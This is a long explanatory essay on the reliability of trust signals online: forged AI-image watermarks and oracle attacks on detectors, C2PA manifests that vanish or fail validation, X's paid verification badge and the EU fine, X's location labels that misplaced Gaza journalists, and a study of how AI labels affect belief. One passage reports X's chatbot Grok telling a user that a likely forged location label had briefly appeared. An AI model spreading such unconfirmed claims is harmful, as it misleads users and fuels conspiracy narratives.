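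Forgery detectors can be wrong. One existing detector that Wang and colleagues tested caught only 20% to 24% of the newly generated forgeries, but it also flagged 97% to 98% of genuine watermarked pictures that someone had blurred. A person who posted a properly watermarked but slightly blurred AI image would almost always have been falsely accused of forgery. The new watermark includes an "unverified" result for pictures too damaged to check, which should prevent some of these accusations.

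The new defence assumes that forgers cannot see the secret parts of the detector or send it test pictures. A public checking site would weaken that assumption, because an attacker could submit many altered versions of an image and learn from the results. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. Young and colleagues recommend protections such as several watermarks or separate keys before a company opens its detector to the public. Some new labelling laws require public checking tools, so companies may not be able to keep their detectors private.

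Another kind of watermark consists of faint marks added to a finished picture. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, showed that an attacker could forge several watermarks of this kind, each from a single marked image, without knowing how the watermark worked. The researchers, most of them at Meta, included one of Meta's own watermarks in the tests. None of these three studies tested Google's SynthID, the watermark that Gemini checks for, so their success rates may not apply to it.

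Some companies also want to use watermarks to show that a photograph is real. According to heise online, Nikon and the news agency AFP have been developing one that would survive the loss of a file's metadata. Someone who forged that mark on an AI image would make it look like a real photograph, while a stolen AI watermark makes a real photograph look AI-generated. A company should test for both kinds of forgery before it uses watermarks to identify both real and AI-generated pictures.

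### Labels that disappear

Most readers see only a copy that a platform has resized or a screenshot that somebody has reposted, and either process can remove the manifest. An AI image then loses its disclosure, and a real photograph loses its proof of origin. The reader cannot tell the two apart, or distinguish either from a file that never had a manifest.

Platforms that read manifests handle them in different ways. Young and colleagues made an image with Microsoft Designer on February 17, 2026, attached Content Credentials and posted it on several sites. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to add one, which a dishonest uploader presumably would not do. Five examples are too few to show how often each platform loses a manifest. A proper audit would require uploading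 many kinds of signed files and inspecting the copies users can download.

Indicator found that platforms correctly labelled only a third of its AI posts. Lost metadata may be only part of the reason, because many AI-generated files never had any. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

Removing metadata protects some users, since a photograph's hidden data can reveal where they live. A platform could delete the location and sign a new manifest for the resized copy. That would preserve the picture's history, but readers would have to trust the platform as well as the camera.

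A manifest can also fail validation even though nobody has changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues examined an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot programme. The image passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because certificates expire. American law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months, so a signature that stops working after 12 months could make a genuine record look suspect when somebody needs it.

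### C2PA's fixes

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. Its rules permit only one method, in which the validator queries the issuer about a particular certificate. The issuer could then learn whose pictures someone was checking, which might endanger a journalist or a source. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could instead download a list of all revoked certificates, a method C2PA forbids. Validators could then reject revoked certificates without revealing to the issuer which one they were checking.

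C2PA's main answer to unreliable products is its conformance programme, which began in 2025. Young and colleagues describe it as a way to certify signing tools, validators and certificate issuers, and to keep the public trust list up to date. Golaszewski and colleagues studied version 0.1 of the programme and found that certification relied largely on companies' own reports, that nobody examined a product's functions or source code, and that validators had no security requirements. C2PA may have improved the programme since, but the disagreement between two conforming validators about the Nikon image supports their criticism. Microsoft also helped to found C2PA, so an independent assessment deserves more weight on this point.

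Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, released in January 2026, also lets certificates record how secure the signing device or program is. Young and colleagues note that there is no guidance yet on how to display these security levels, and they expect platforms to handle them inconsistently. A platform that showed the same badge for every level would lose most of the benefit of recording them.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. That advice is right if relying on C2PA means accepting a green tick as sufficient proof, but it would go too far if it stopped an editor from using a valid manifest alongside a second photographer's pictures and an interview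 with the witness. Accepting a revoked certificate is still a failure at the job C2PA promised to do, even though that job is narrower than establishing whether a picture is true.

Outsiders could test the fixes with a public set of deliberately faulty files, including one with a revoked certificate, one with a replaced timestamp and one with a changed location. Horshack's pug image would be a good first entry. Every conforming validator should reject each file or give the same clear warning. The set should also include valid files, since a validator that rejected everything would otherwise pass, and testers should check those files again after their certificates expire.

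Testers could also measure how long validators take to start rejecting a certificate after someone reports that an attacker is misusing it. Camera makers could give independent researchers a model before its release and pay them to make it sign a false picture. Watermark developers could likewise pay researchers to fool a public detector before its release, allowing them as many attempts as a real user would get.

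Tests should concentrate on the kinds of signed pictures that somebody has a reason to forge, because the error rate for all signed pictures can be much lower than the rate among those people dispute. Suppose a news site has 100,000 signed photographs and 10 are false, which is one in 10,000. Forgers tend to choose subjects that people argue about, so all 10 might be among 50 photographs that readers dispute. One in five of the disputed photographs would then be false.

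## Verification badges that do not verify identity

A badge on an account, like a signed photograph, is only as trustworthy as whoever vouched for the person behind it. From 2009 to 2022, Twitter (now X) did the vouching itself, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined the company partly over its badge. Twitter gave its blue check to well-known people and organisations at risk of impersonation. They had to confirm their identity and show that they were notable, and Twitter made sure that they knew of the account and approved of it, even if someone else, such as a celebrity's assistant, wrote the posts.

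Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On November 9 the company began selling its blue verification badge for $7.99 a month. It still used the word "verified" but no longer confirmed who the buyer was.

### The fake Eli Lilly account

Impostors immediately bought badges for fake accounts of Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the games company Valve. Another badged account, posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly, announced that insulin was now free. Twitter paused badge sales on November 11, two days after they began.

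Eli Lilly's shares fell the day after the tweet, but the timing alone does not show that the tweet caused the fall. Many people still say that an $8 badge cost the company billions of dollars in market value. To support that claim, someone would have to compare Eli Lilly's shares with those of other drug makers that day and rule out other news. The impersonation did happen, and it could have misled people who need insulin regardless of its effect on the shares.

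When sales resumed in December, buyers needed an account at least 90 days old and a verified phone number. Musk had also announced separate gold checks for companies and grey ones for governments. These changes made it harder to set up a convincing impostor account quickly, but buyers of the blue check still did not have to prove who they were. In April 2023 the company began removing the check from people who had earned it under the old rules but did not subscribe. It later introduced ID verification using government documents, but subscribers could skip it and keep the badge.

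### Why the Commission fined X

The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives users or impairs their ability to make informed decisions. On December 5, 2025, the Commission imposed the first fine under the Act, €120 million: €45 million for the verification badge, €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data, and €35 million for an inadequate public archive of advertisements.

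The European Commission objected that X had kept the old badge's appearance after dropping the identity check behind it. Clicking on the badge opened a window that read "This account is verified". If the user had also shown an identity document, the window added that the account "has been ID verified", so only the letters "ID" indicated the identity check. Readers needed three clicks to reach a separate help page explaining the ordinary badge.

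X replied that staff reviewed every application. The Commission calculated from X's figures that each review took at most 53 to 79 seconds on average, too little time to establish someone's identity. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that outsiders could reproduce most of the evidence in the decision. They cannot reproduce this calculation, however, because the public version blacks out the numbers of applications and reviewers.

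The best evidence that the badge could mislead people came from X. The company acknowledged in a risk assessment that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities, and that these accounts could then have "undue influence over their civic beliefs". X also told the Commission that it had never tested how users understood the badge.

The Commission also cited a 2023 survey by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, in which more than half of respondents thought the blue check still required proof of identity. X objected that the sample was small and American, that the survey took place soon after the change, and that the Commission had not tested European users. Early in the investigation, Germany's regulator had advised that X's explanation was transparent and that press coverage should have made people aware of the change.

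The Commission answered that the German assessment was only preliminary. X had more than 100 million users in the EU, and most of the coverage was in English. The Commission also argued that it did not need a consumer test to show that calling unverified accounts "verified" was deceptive. That argument is persuasive about the wording, but nobody in the case measured how many Europeans misunderstood the badge in 2025.

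The decision does not require X to verify its users, bring back the old rules or stop selling badges. The Commission asked X to make four changes:

- stop describing users as verified when no reliable check has taken place
- explain the badge more clearly and prominently
- stop boosting badge holders' posts in a misleading way
- publicise the changes

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the decision in January 2026 and called the fine a punishment for defending free speech. One of their examples was a Donald Duck parody account whose badge the Commission had criticised, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* (Jackson and Szóka, 2026) disputes the Republicans' reading. The parody example is weak because X could keep selling the account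 a badge as long as it did not call the account verified.

### From "verified" to "Premium"

Musk had been attacking the case since the preliminary findings in 2024, when he claimed that the Commission had offered X "an illegal secret deal" to censor speech quietly. Fortune (2024) noted that he gave no further details. After the fine, he called for the EU to be abolished. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X banned the Commission's advertising account, and X's head of product accused the account of trying to use an exploit.

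X appealed in February 2026 but still had to comply with the decision or risk further penalties. In March it proposed changes to the badge. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said officials would "carefully assess" the changes but did not describe them.

X says on its help page that it now calls users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) "Premium" instead of "verified". It adds, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." X also says there that the blue check does not mean it has verified anyone's identity.

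This is more honest, but the blue check looks the same, and people scrolling through posts see the check rather than the explanation. X had already tried explaining the check with a prominent disclaimer in the months before the fine, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk tries to avoid EU wrath* (2025). The Commission decided that the changes X made between May and September 2025 did not appear to solve the problem. X's help page still offers subscribers higher placement for their replies, although the Commission had asked X to stop misleading amplification.

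In July 2026, while X's appeal was still under way, the Commission accepted a compliance plan from X. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) covers only the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It does not mention the badge, so it is not evidence that the Commission considers the new "premium" wording sufficient. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) mentions that wording alongside the plan, which could give the impression that the Commission had approved it.

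### What the badge is worth to a fraudster

Xiao, Wang and colleagues also tracked 2.85 million accounts to see which gained or lost a check when the rules changed. The European Commission quotes their finding that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies "more commonly gain blue check verification after the changes". The researchers took this as a sign that people were exploiting misunderstanding of the badge. That is plausible, but some promoters may have subscribed mainly to make their replies more prominent, and promoting a cryptocurrency is not necessarily fraud.

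In 2023 a customer of a travel booking service complained to what looked like the company's official account on X about a missing refund. The account had a blue check, but it belonged to an impostor who tried to defraud customers.

In *Renting credibility*, a July post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue that such fraud is now routine. They write that a user's main feed is likely to contain accounts pushing dubious investments, and that nearly all of these accounts have the check. They give no sample or counts. They also believe that X boosts paying accounts. If it does, honest accounts in the feed will also tend to have checks, so the observation does not show that scammers are especially likely to buy one.

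BEUC also says that a subscription from $3 a month provides extra reach and the badge. X's help page lists higher placement for replies under the cheapest tier, Basic, but lists the badge only under Premium and Premium+. If $3 is the Basic price, that subscription does not include the badge. This hardly weakens BEUC's main argument, since one successful scam would pay for many months of either subscription. BEUC adds that X does not treat these boosted posts as advertisements, so they do not appear in its advertising archive, where outsiders could look for scams.

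A badge helps a reader identify a genuine account only if genuine accounts are much more likely to have it than impostors are. In a hypothetical example, a search for an actor finds one genuine account and nine impostors. If the actor's account always has a badge and 1% of impostors get one by mistake, an account with a badge has a 92% chance of being genuine. Now suppose anyone can buy the badge, and half of genuine account holders and a third of impostors do. The chance falls to 14%, barely better than the 10% from picking an account at random.

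### The case for selling badges

The old system was unfair to people Twitter did not consider notable. Impersonation could also harm a local reporter or a small shop, but they might not have been able to get a badge. Musk called the arrangement a "lords & peasants system". Neowin's *From authenticity to subscription* describes the paid badge as part of X's effort to "democratise the platform".

Twitter's own checks were also imperfect. The company paused the programme in 2017 because people were confused about what the badge meant. In 2021 it tried to open verification to more people but stopped after receiving many requests and mistakenly approving some fake accounts. X cited this history in its defence. The European Commission replied that Twitter had at least made a good-faith effort to verify people, and that X should have known from Twitter's difficulties in 2021 how hard it is to verify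 everyone.

Charging for badges can also reduce spam, since 1,000 accounts at $8 a month each would cost a spammer $8,000 a month. But an impostor needs only one account, and a former Twitter employee told the Commission that the price is trivial for a government running a manipulation campaign. The Commission accepted that a policy that made fake accounts less likely to have badges might be "reasonable and even desirable", but it objected to X presenting this lower risk as verification.

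The paid badge is also open to people who cannot safely use their real names, such as a dissident who subscribes under a pseudonym. A rule that every badge must show a confirmed name would exclude them. X could keep this benefit and still give the paid badge a different shape from the one that used to mean a confirmed identity.

Selling the old badge harmed some of the people who had earned it. If a journalist refused to pay and someone impersonating them subscribed, only the impostor's account had the badge. Anyone who relied on it to choose between the two accounts would have trusted the impostor.

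A missing badge is weak evidence that an account is fake. The account's owner may not want to pay, or may be unable to subscribe because of US sanctions. When someone changes their name, handle or profile photo, X also removes the badge until staff have reviewed the account again. This makes it harder for a subscriber to get a badge and then rename the account after a bank, but a charity that updates its logo during an emergency appeal could lose its badge when donors are looking for it.

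Paid placement creates a similar problem. In 2023 the French body that oversees campaign finance announced that candidates could not use X's paid boost in the six months before an election. An impostor who paid for the boost could then have their replies placed above those of a candidate who followed the rule.

### A genuine account in the wrong hands

In 2026 attackers took over Microsoft's real X account, which has more than 13 million followers. WFMD's *Why verified social media accounts can still lead you into a scam* (2026), a Fox News article published in October, reports that the attackers used the account in an apparent pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters push up the price of something they own and then sell it to the people they persuaded to buy.

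The attackers used Microsoft's X account to repost a message from an account themed around Clippy, the animated paperclip that once offered help in Microsoft Office. The Clippy account was promoting a cryptocurrency named $Clippy. A second post from Microsoft's account appeared to apologise for the first, but Microsoft said it had not written that one either. Followers who waited for a correction there would therefore have read another message from the attackers. Microsoft later secured its account.

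Even a perfect identity check when Microsoft opened the account would not have prevented this, because a badge can show who controlled an account on the day of the check but not who has the password now. The certificate in Nikon's camera had a similar limit.

X's review after a change of name or photograph would not necessarily stop an attacker like this, who has good reason to keep both. Better login security would help, and a platform could suspend the badge when it detects a suspicious login. Readers should confirm a surprising financial announcement through a source the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the company's own website.

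### Meta Verified and Bluesky

Meta Verified, the paid badge on Facebook and Instagram, requires a government-issued photo ID, according to the European Commission. This protects much better against an impostor who has only a credit card and a phone number. A criminal could still try a stolen or forged document, though that takes more effort than paying for a subscription.

Confirming someone's name does not show that they are the person a reader has in mind. When Meta began selling verification, it dropped its requirements that an account be notable and unique. Someone who shares an actor's name could therefore get a badge by showing genuine identification, and fans could follow the wrong person even though the badge was accurate. Requiring ID also excludes people who have no suitable document or do not trust Meta with a copy.

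Bluesky, a smaller social network, introduced a different system in 2025. It verifies some accounts itself and lets selected organisations, such as newspapers, verify others. Users can click on a badge to see who issued it. A newspaper already knows its reporters, so it can confirm both their identity and their job without checking passports, which is more useful to most readers than confirming a legal name.

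A newspaper that gives its reporters badges has to withdraw them promptly when reporters leave, or their accounts will keep showing a connection that no longer exists. Freelancers and people in places without a trusted organisation may have nobody to vouch for them. Bluesky also lets people use a web domain they control as their username. A username that matches a newspaper's official web address is good evidence of a link to the newspaper, but a fraudster can register an address with one letter changed and pass the same technical check.

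## When a location label puts someone in the wrong country

On November 22, 2025, X added a panel called "About this account", which opens when a user clicks on the date an account joined. According to Indicator, the panel shows the country or region where the account is based, how often its username has changed, how it connects to X (for instance, through the web or a particular country's app store) and when X verified it, if it did. On November 23, Israel's foreign ministry used the panel to accuse a journalist in Gaza of reporting from Poland.

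### How X decides where an account is

X bases the label on an account's IP addresses. Internet providers hold blocks of these addresses, and databases match each block to a place, which may be far from the user. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that X also compares the addresses used when the account was created with more recent ones. X's older help page, *How to change your country settings*, lists GPS, wireless networks and phone masts among the location data X may receive. TechRadar's *X could show if you're using a VPN* notes that X had not explained which data it uses for the label.

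The meaning of the separate app-store entry is even less clear. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025), a report by NPR, suggests that "Connected via" the United Kingdom might mean only that someone registered the account there. X had not defined the term.

Travel causes some of the errors. Three NBC journalists found that X placed them in countries they had recently visited, according to Michigan Public. X updates the label on a delayed, randomised schedule to protect privacy, and PiunikaWeb says a wrong label generally corrects itself within 30 days. When Soch Fact Check tested the feature, a team member's label did not change after she moved.

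Other errors come from the route the data takes. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, acknowledged a problem with Starlink, a satellite internet service. A traveller's data can also pass through the country of the company that sold their SIM card, and people can use a VPN to send data through another country on purpose.

Shared accounts are harder to label because they may have no single correct location. One political account, The Resonance, told The Jerusalem Post that several people ran it from three places. X briefly listed the singer Mariah Carey's account as being in Israel, which led to calls for a boycott. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *What X’s New Location Feature Is Revealing* reports that the error was later traced to account-management tools. Sometimes nobody explains the error. Fortune (2025) found the American author Hank Green's account listed in Japan.

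X's location panel carries a notice that recent travel or temporary relocation can affect the location, and an exclamation mark appears if X suspects a VPN or another proxy (a server that relays a user's traffic). But the mark is poor evidence that someone is hiding their location. Ortutay (2025) points out in *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA ...* that some internet providers use proxies without the customer doing anything. In *X’s New “Account Based In” Warning Is Confusing Users* (Verma, 2025), a technology blogger describes getting the proxy warning on two accounts that X had correctly placed in India.

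Within days, the company also removed the country where each account was created, because blocks of IP addresses change hands over time and the data was unreliable for old accounts. Bier blamed an outdated database process for other errors and promised to fix them that week, according to Social Media Today.

### Motasem Dalloul

Motasem Dalloul is an English-language journalist in Gaza City who lost his wife and three children in Israeli attacks. On November 22, X users began sharing screenshots of his account panel, which listed Poland as his location and the United Kingdom as his app store. One user mocked Dalloul's post about the cold in Gaza's tents, according to Middle East Eye's *Gaza journalist falsely accused of 'fake reporting' by Israel* (2025).

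On November 23 the Israeli foreign ministry praised X for having "ripped mask off countless fake 'Gazan' accounts", JNS reports. Later that day it posted Dalloul's screenshot, called him a fake journalist and added, "Reporting from Gaza is fake & not reliable." The post reached nearly two million users, according to *How Israeli Propagandists Used X’s Location Feature To Target a Gaza Journalist* (2025), by the Arabic and English fact-checking site Misbar. Misbar also noticed that none of the shared screenshots included the accuracy warning on Dalloul's panel. The omission may not have been deliberate, since the warning appears only when someone clicks an icon, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

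Dalloul replied the same day with a video of tents and flattened buildings, and asked whether anyone recognised them from Poland. Some users answered that he had filmed himself in front of a green screen. Others shared a picture that seemed to show him with a woman in Poland, which Dalloul said was AI-generated. Kashif's *Israeli accounts cast doubt on whereabouts of journalist Moatasem Dalloul* (2025) found that someone had edited his face into a tourist's photograph posted in May. Nobody has established whether that person used AI. Middle East Eye reports that pro-Israel users posted other doctored or AI-generated images of him.

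On November 24 he appeared on a podcast hosted by Daniel Mael, a Jewish writer, with the same tents and rubble behind him. He explained that the war had destroyed much of Gaza's network and that he went online with an eSIM, a SIM card that the user downloads. He told Turkey's state news agency that the eSIM came from Plus, a Polish-owned company, according to TRT World's *Palestinian journalist in Gaza refutes Israel’s allegations of reporting from abroad*. The British app store was listed because he had opened his X account in 2012 while studying in London.

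The evidence that he was in Gaza is strong. Misbar found that the shadow on his jacket moved as he did, and that a girl walked past behind him in one video. During the podcast, a child went into a tent. These details count against a fake background, though they don't identify the place on their own. The Turkish agency reported speaking to him in his tent, beside the ruins of his house in the Zeitoun neighbourhood. None of the three fact-checks describes matching his surroundings to satellite images, which would have been more direct proof.

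The eSIM explanation relies mainly on Dalloul's account, but it is plausible. Middle East Eye reports that many people in Gaza rely on donated eSIMs, some of which route their traffic through Europe. X has the connection records that could confirm the explanation. When Misbar published its findings on November 26, the Israeli foreign ministry had not corrected its claim.

### Mohammad Smiry and the man "in London"

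X placed Mohammad Smiry, another Palestinian journalist with a large following, in Indonesia. He wrote that his brother lived there and had access to his account. A screenshot published by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate shows "East Asia & Pacific" instead. This is consistent with what he wrote, because users can switch the label from a country to a region.

Smiry's case is less certain than Dalloul's. None of the reports on it independently confirmed that his brother lived in Indonesia and had used the account, or that Smiry was in Gaza at the time. If his explanation is true, X may have correctly detected a connection from Indonesia and still misled readers about where Smiry was.

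NPR also described an unnamed man in Gaza whose panel read "Connected via United Kingdom App Store". He is almost certainly Dalloul, since he said in a video that he had left Gaza only in 2012, for a master's degree in London. NPR thought he was among the people the foreign ministry had attacked in its first post, which mentioned one account holder "in London". If so, the ministry mistook his app store's country for his location, then said later the same day that he was in Poland.

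The ministry did have some reason for suspicion. The Jerusalem Post listed many accounts that claimed to be in Gaza but that X placed elsewhere. Some asked for donations, and anyone asked for money would want to know about the mismatch. One of these accounts had raised $34,000, and several signs pointed to Nigeria, though the newspaper acknowledged that the person might be real.

But a foreign label is much weaker evidence that an account is fake in Gaza than in Ohio. Suppose that half of a group of disputed accounts are impostors and that 95% of the impostors get a foreign label. If only 1% of the genuine accounts get one, an account with a foreign label has a 99% chance of being an impostor. If 40% of the genuine accounts get one, because their owners use foreign eSIMs, the chance falls to 70%. These numbers are invented. Nobody has published the real ones for Gaza, and they can't be worked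 out from the accuracy of X's label for the average user.

### The Homeland Security screenshot

Even a correct label can be replaced with a forged picture of one. As the feature was launching, screenshots and a video circulated that seemed to show the US Department of Homeland Security's account based in Tel Aviv. Al Bawaba's *Is the US Homeland Security X account based in Israel?* (2025) attributes the video to a user called "sneedfeeder", who claimed to have special access to the feature. One post with the screenshot drew over 39.7 million views, according to MEAWW's *Is Department of Homeland Security running its official X account from Israel?*

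Bier said that X had never shown a location for any account with a grey government check, and that the department's account had used only American IP addresses since its creation. Axios reports that the department replied that "screenshots are easy to forge, videos are easy to manipulate". The picture also suggested a forgery because it gave the location as Tel Aviv, a city, and the panel normally shows only countries or regions.

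The picture was probably fake, but nobody has proved it. MEAWW reports that the fact-checking site Snopes could not confirm that the label had ever appeared. Al Bawaba found that the account's page gave the United States as its base. That conflicts with Bier's statement, unless Al Bawaba was reading the location the department had typed into its profile. Bier's statement also depends on records that only X can see.

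Grok, X's chatbot, made the confusion worse. According to Middle East Eye, the chatbot told a user that X had "briefly showed" the account in Tel Aviv, probably because of a glitch. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which campaigns against antisemitism, counted 11% more posts claiming that Israel or Jews controlled the American government than in the previous two days.

Other cases offer firmer evidence of forgery. Ortutay reports that NewsGuard found several fake screenshots by one user that appeared to show accounts had been created overseas. Some of the accused accounts belonged to Americans.

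A genuine screenshot can also go out of date, which makes forgeries harder to expose. In India, the ruling BJP used location labels to accuse the opposition Congress party of relying on foreign influencers. Congress supporters could point to screenshots that placed a BJP account in Ireland. ThePrint could not verify them because the label read India by then, and either the label might have changed or the screenshots might have been fake. Asianet Newsable reported that one BJP politician cited a label placing Congress leader Pawan Khera's account in the United States, although the same panel listed India's app store and warned that the location might be wrong.

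### The impostors it exposed

The label also exposed people who were misleading their followers. NewsGuard identified several popular accounts that supposedly belonged to politically minded Americans but were based in Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa, according to Ortutay. She also describes @BarronTNews_, an account with more than 580,000 followers that gave its location as "Mar A Lago", President Trump's home in Florida. X placed it in Eastern Europe. According to The Week's *X’s location update exposes international troll industry*, the digital investigator Benjamin Strick found a network of supposed "Trump-supporting independent women" who called themselves "real Americans" but whom X placed in Thailand. Axios reports that several of these accounts later disappeared.

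The best confirmation of X's location labels came from the account owners. Trump had shared a screenshot of a post by TRUMP_ARMY_, an account with more than half a million followers. BBC's *How X's new location feature exposed big US politics accounts* reports that after X placed the account in India, its owner changed the profile to "an Indian who loves America, President Trump, Musk!" The owner of an Ivanka Trump fan account, which X placed in Nigeria, wrote that some people outside the United States genuinely supported Trump. That may well be true, and a foreign supporter is not automatically an impostor. But readers may weigh a post about voting differently if they know the writer cannot vote.

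Supporters of other causes were misled too. The user behind a "proud Democrat" account deleted it after X placed it in Kenya. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, had long suspected that Iran's government controlled some accounts that promoted Scottish independence. One of them turned out to connect through an Iranian Android app, which was useful evidence because he already had other reasons for his suspicion.

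Money probably explains many of the false identities. In *On the Internet No One Knows You’re a “MAGA patriot” in Lagos*, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta points out that X pays popular accounts a share of its advertising revenue, so someone abroad can profit from making Americans angry. She praises X for showing users where such accounts are based, and notes that Facebook did so years earlier.

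Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 accounts whose profiles claimed an American location and mentioned American politics. X placed half of them abroad and half in the United States. The researchers counted posts and replies for seven weeks before the location labels launched and 14 weeks after. The accounts placed abroad became 13.1% less active relative to the others.

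The drop was 29.2% for accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, while accounts placed in Europe hardly changed. Chuai and colleagues think this is because Americans are more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia, so fewer of the accounts placed there had anything to hide. Before the launch, the accounts placed abroad had also posted more scam and cryptocurrency material than the others, but they did not lean further left or right. This is good evidence that the label discouraged some deceptive accounts, but it does not prove that any particular account was deceptive, since an honest user frightened by the label might also post less.

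### No measured error rate

Nobody outside X appears to have measured how often the label is wrong. The NBC journalists' cases show that errors affected ordinary users, but NPR does not report how many of their colleagues checked their labels, so we can't calculate even a rough error rate. Chuai and colleagues took X's labels as given. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, could not confirm X's data.

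X's own figure for the accuracy of its location labels varies between reports. The BBC attributes a figure of 99% to Bier, who promised nearly 99.99% after an update. At 99%, there would be about a hundred times as many errors as at 99.99%.

Chuai and colleagues' sample shows why the difference matters. They began with 261,250 accounts that claimed to be American and political, and found 4,100 that X placed abroad and that met their criteria. If nearly all the 261,250 really were in the United States, X's possible accuracy rates would have these consequences:

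| Accuracy of the label | Americans wrongly placed abroad | As a share of 4,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 2,600 | 64% |
| 99.9% | About 260 | 6% |
| 99.99% | About 26 | 0.6% |

Most of the apparent impostors could be innocent Americans if the labels are 99% accurate, but hardly any would be at 99.99%. This calculation is rough because X's accuracy may differ between countries and the researchers did not set out to estimate how common mismatches are. The strong reaction among accounts in Africa and Asia suggests that many of those labels were right. The Verge, quoted by The Week, called it "extremely unlikely" that technical errors explained even a majority of the exposed accounts. But X needs to make clear which accuracy figure it means if its own figure is its only evidence.

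### When a correct label is dangerous

Making the label more accurate would not resolve the objection in Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), which argues that X exposes people's locations without meaningful consent. Users can show a region instead of a country, but cannot hide their location entirely. Journalists and activists who have fled a repressive government may depend on anonymity, because some governments pursue their critics abroad. A warning that someone is using a VPN could also draw attention to a person who needs one. Human Rights Watch wants X to turn the feature off or let users opt out.

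Linvill treated the Iranian app label as support for his suspicion that the Iranian government ran certain accounts. The Jerusalem Post found the same label on the accounts of government opponents who use VPNs because they are afraid. X wrongly placed these users in foreign countries, but that was safer for them than the app label, which correctly suggested that they were in Iran.

X accepts that revealing a location can be dangerous for some people. It hides the locations of government accounts to "prevent acts of terrorism against government leaders", as Bier put it. An ordinary dissident can only choose to show a region instead of a country, which may offer little protection if other details in their posts narrow down the country.

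Correct labels can also invite abuse. Chuai and colleagues cite research finding that displaying users' locations on the Chinese network Weibo discouraged people from joining discussions about other provinces and increased regional insults. But in experiments on three Chinese platforms, people bullied others less when their own location was visible. Letting users hide their location would protect dissidents, but impostors would also use the option. X could limit that by stating when a user has hidden their location, provided readers do not treat the choice as an admission of guilt.

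### What X would have to publish

X would first need to define "based in". If it means the country where most of an account's recent IP addresses are located, X might count Dalloul's Polish label and the NBC journalists' labels as correct. Readers could then learn little about where people are from a 99.99% accuracy figure. X should also explain what the app-store entry means, how far back its data goes, and which companies help it detect VPNs.

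An independent auditor could then recruit volunteers, confirm where they live and compare those locations with their labels. To support a claim of 99% accuracy, the auditor would need about 300 volunteers, all labeled correctly. A claim of 99.99% would take about 30,000. The auditor should report results separately for people who use foreign eSIMs, satellite connections, VPNs or shared accounts, because X could label nearly everyone correctly and still mislabel most people in Gaza.

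X should also publish how many labels it corrects, how long the corrections take and how many followed a complaint. A dated record of each label would help settle disputes like the one over the Homeland Security account. Publishing every record would reveal where people had travelled, so X could show the records only to an auditor, or let the owner of a disputed account release that account's record.

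## What readers do with right and wrong labels

Israel's foreign ministry treated a label about Motasem Dalloul's internet connection as proof that he was lying about Gaza. Readers can make a similar leap by concluding that a story is false because its picture is labeled as AI-made. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether they do (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2026).

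### True and false claims with real and AI pictures

The study began with five online focus groups, with 18 people from the United States and the EU. Many liked the idea of AI labels, and half said they would think worse of content that had one. A few were surprised that a real photograph could get an AI label. Half worried more about AI pictures without labels than about real ones labelled as AI, and a few reasoned that other photographs of the same event could show that a wrongly labelled one was real. But one group feared that wrong labels on historical photographs could make people question the Holocaust or 9/11.

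In April 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,354 people, about half American and half from the EU. Everyone saw the same 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture and a caption. Six posts covered each combination of a real or AI picture with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture, and a third saw some wrong labels. Participants said whether they believed each claim. One claim was that a mob of migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England.

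Half of the AI pictures came with true claims and half of the real photographs came with false ones, so the labels didn't indicate whether a claim was true, but participants used them to judge the claims anyway. The table compares everyone who saw labels with the group that saw none. The changes in odds are approximate because they come from the study's rounded model coefficients.

| Post | Effect of labels | Change in the odds of a correct answer |
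|---|---|---|
| AI picture, false claim | More people rejected the claim | Up about 25% |
| AI picture, true claim | Fewer people believed the claim | Down about 20% |
| Real photograph, false claim | Fewer people rejected the claim | Down about 15% |
| Real photograph, true claim | No clear change | – |

The benefit in the first row is modest. People correctly rejected false claims 84.9% of the time when the AI picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But labels also made people doubt some true claims and accept some false ones that came with real photographs.

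Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average score fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a standard measure where guessing scores zero. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, so I would conclude little more than that labels failed to improve judgment overall. Koltermann's *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (2026) quotes Höltervennhoff as saying that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate".

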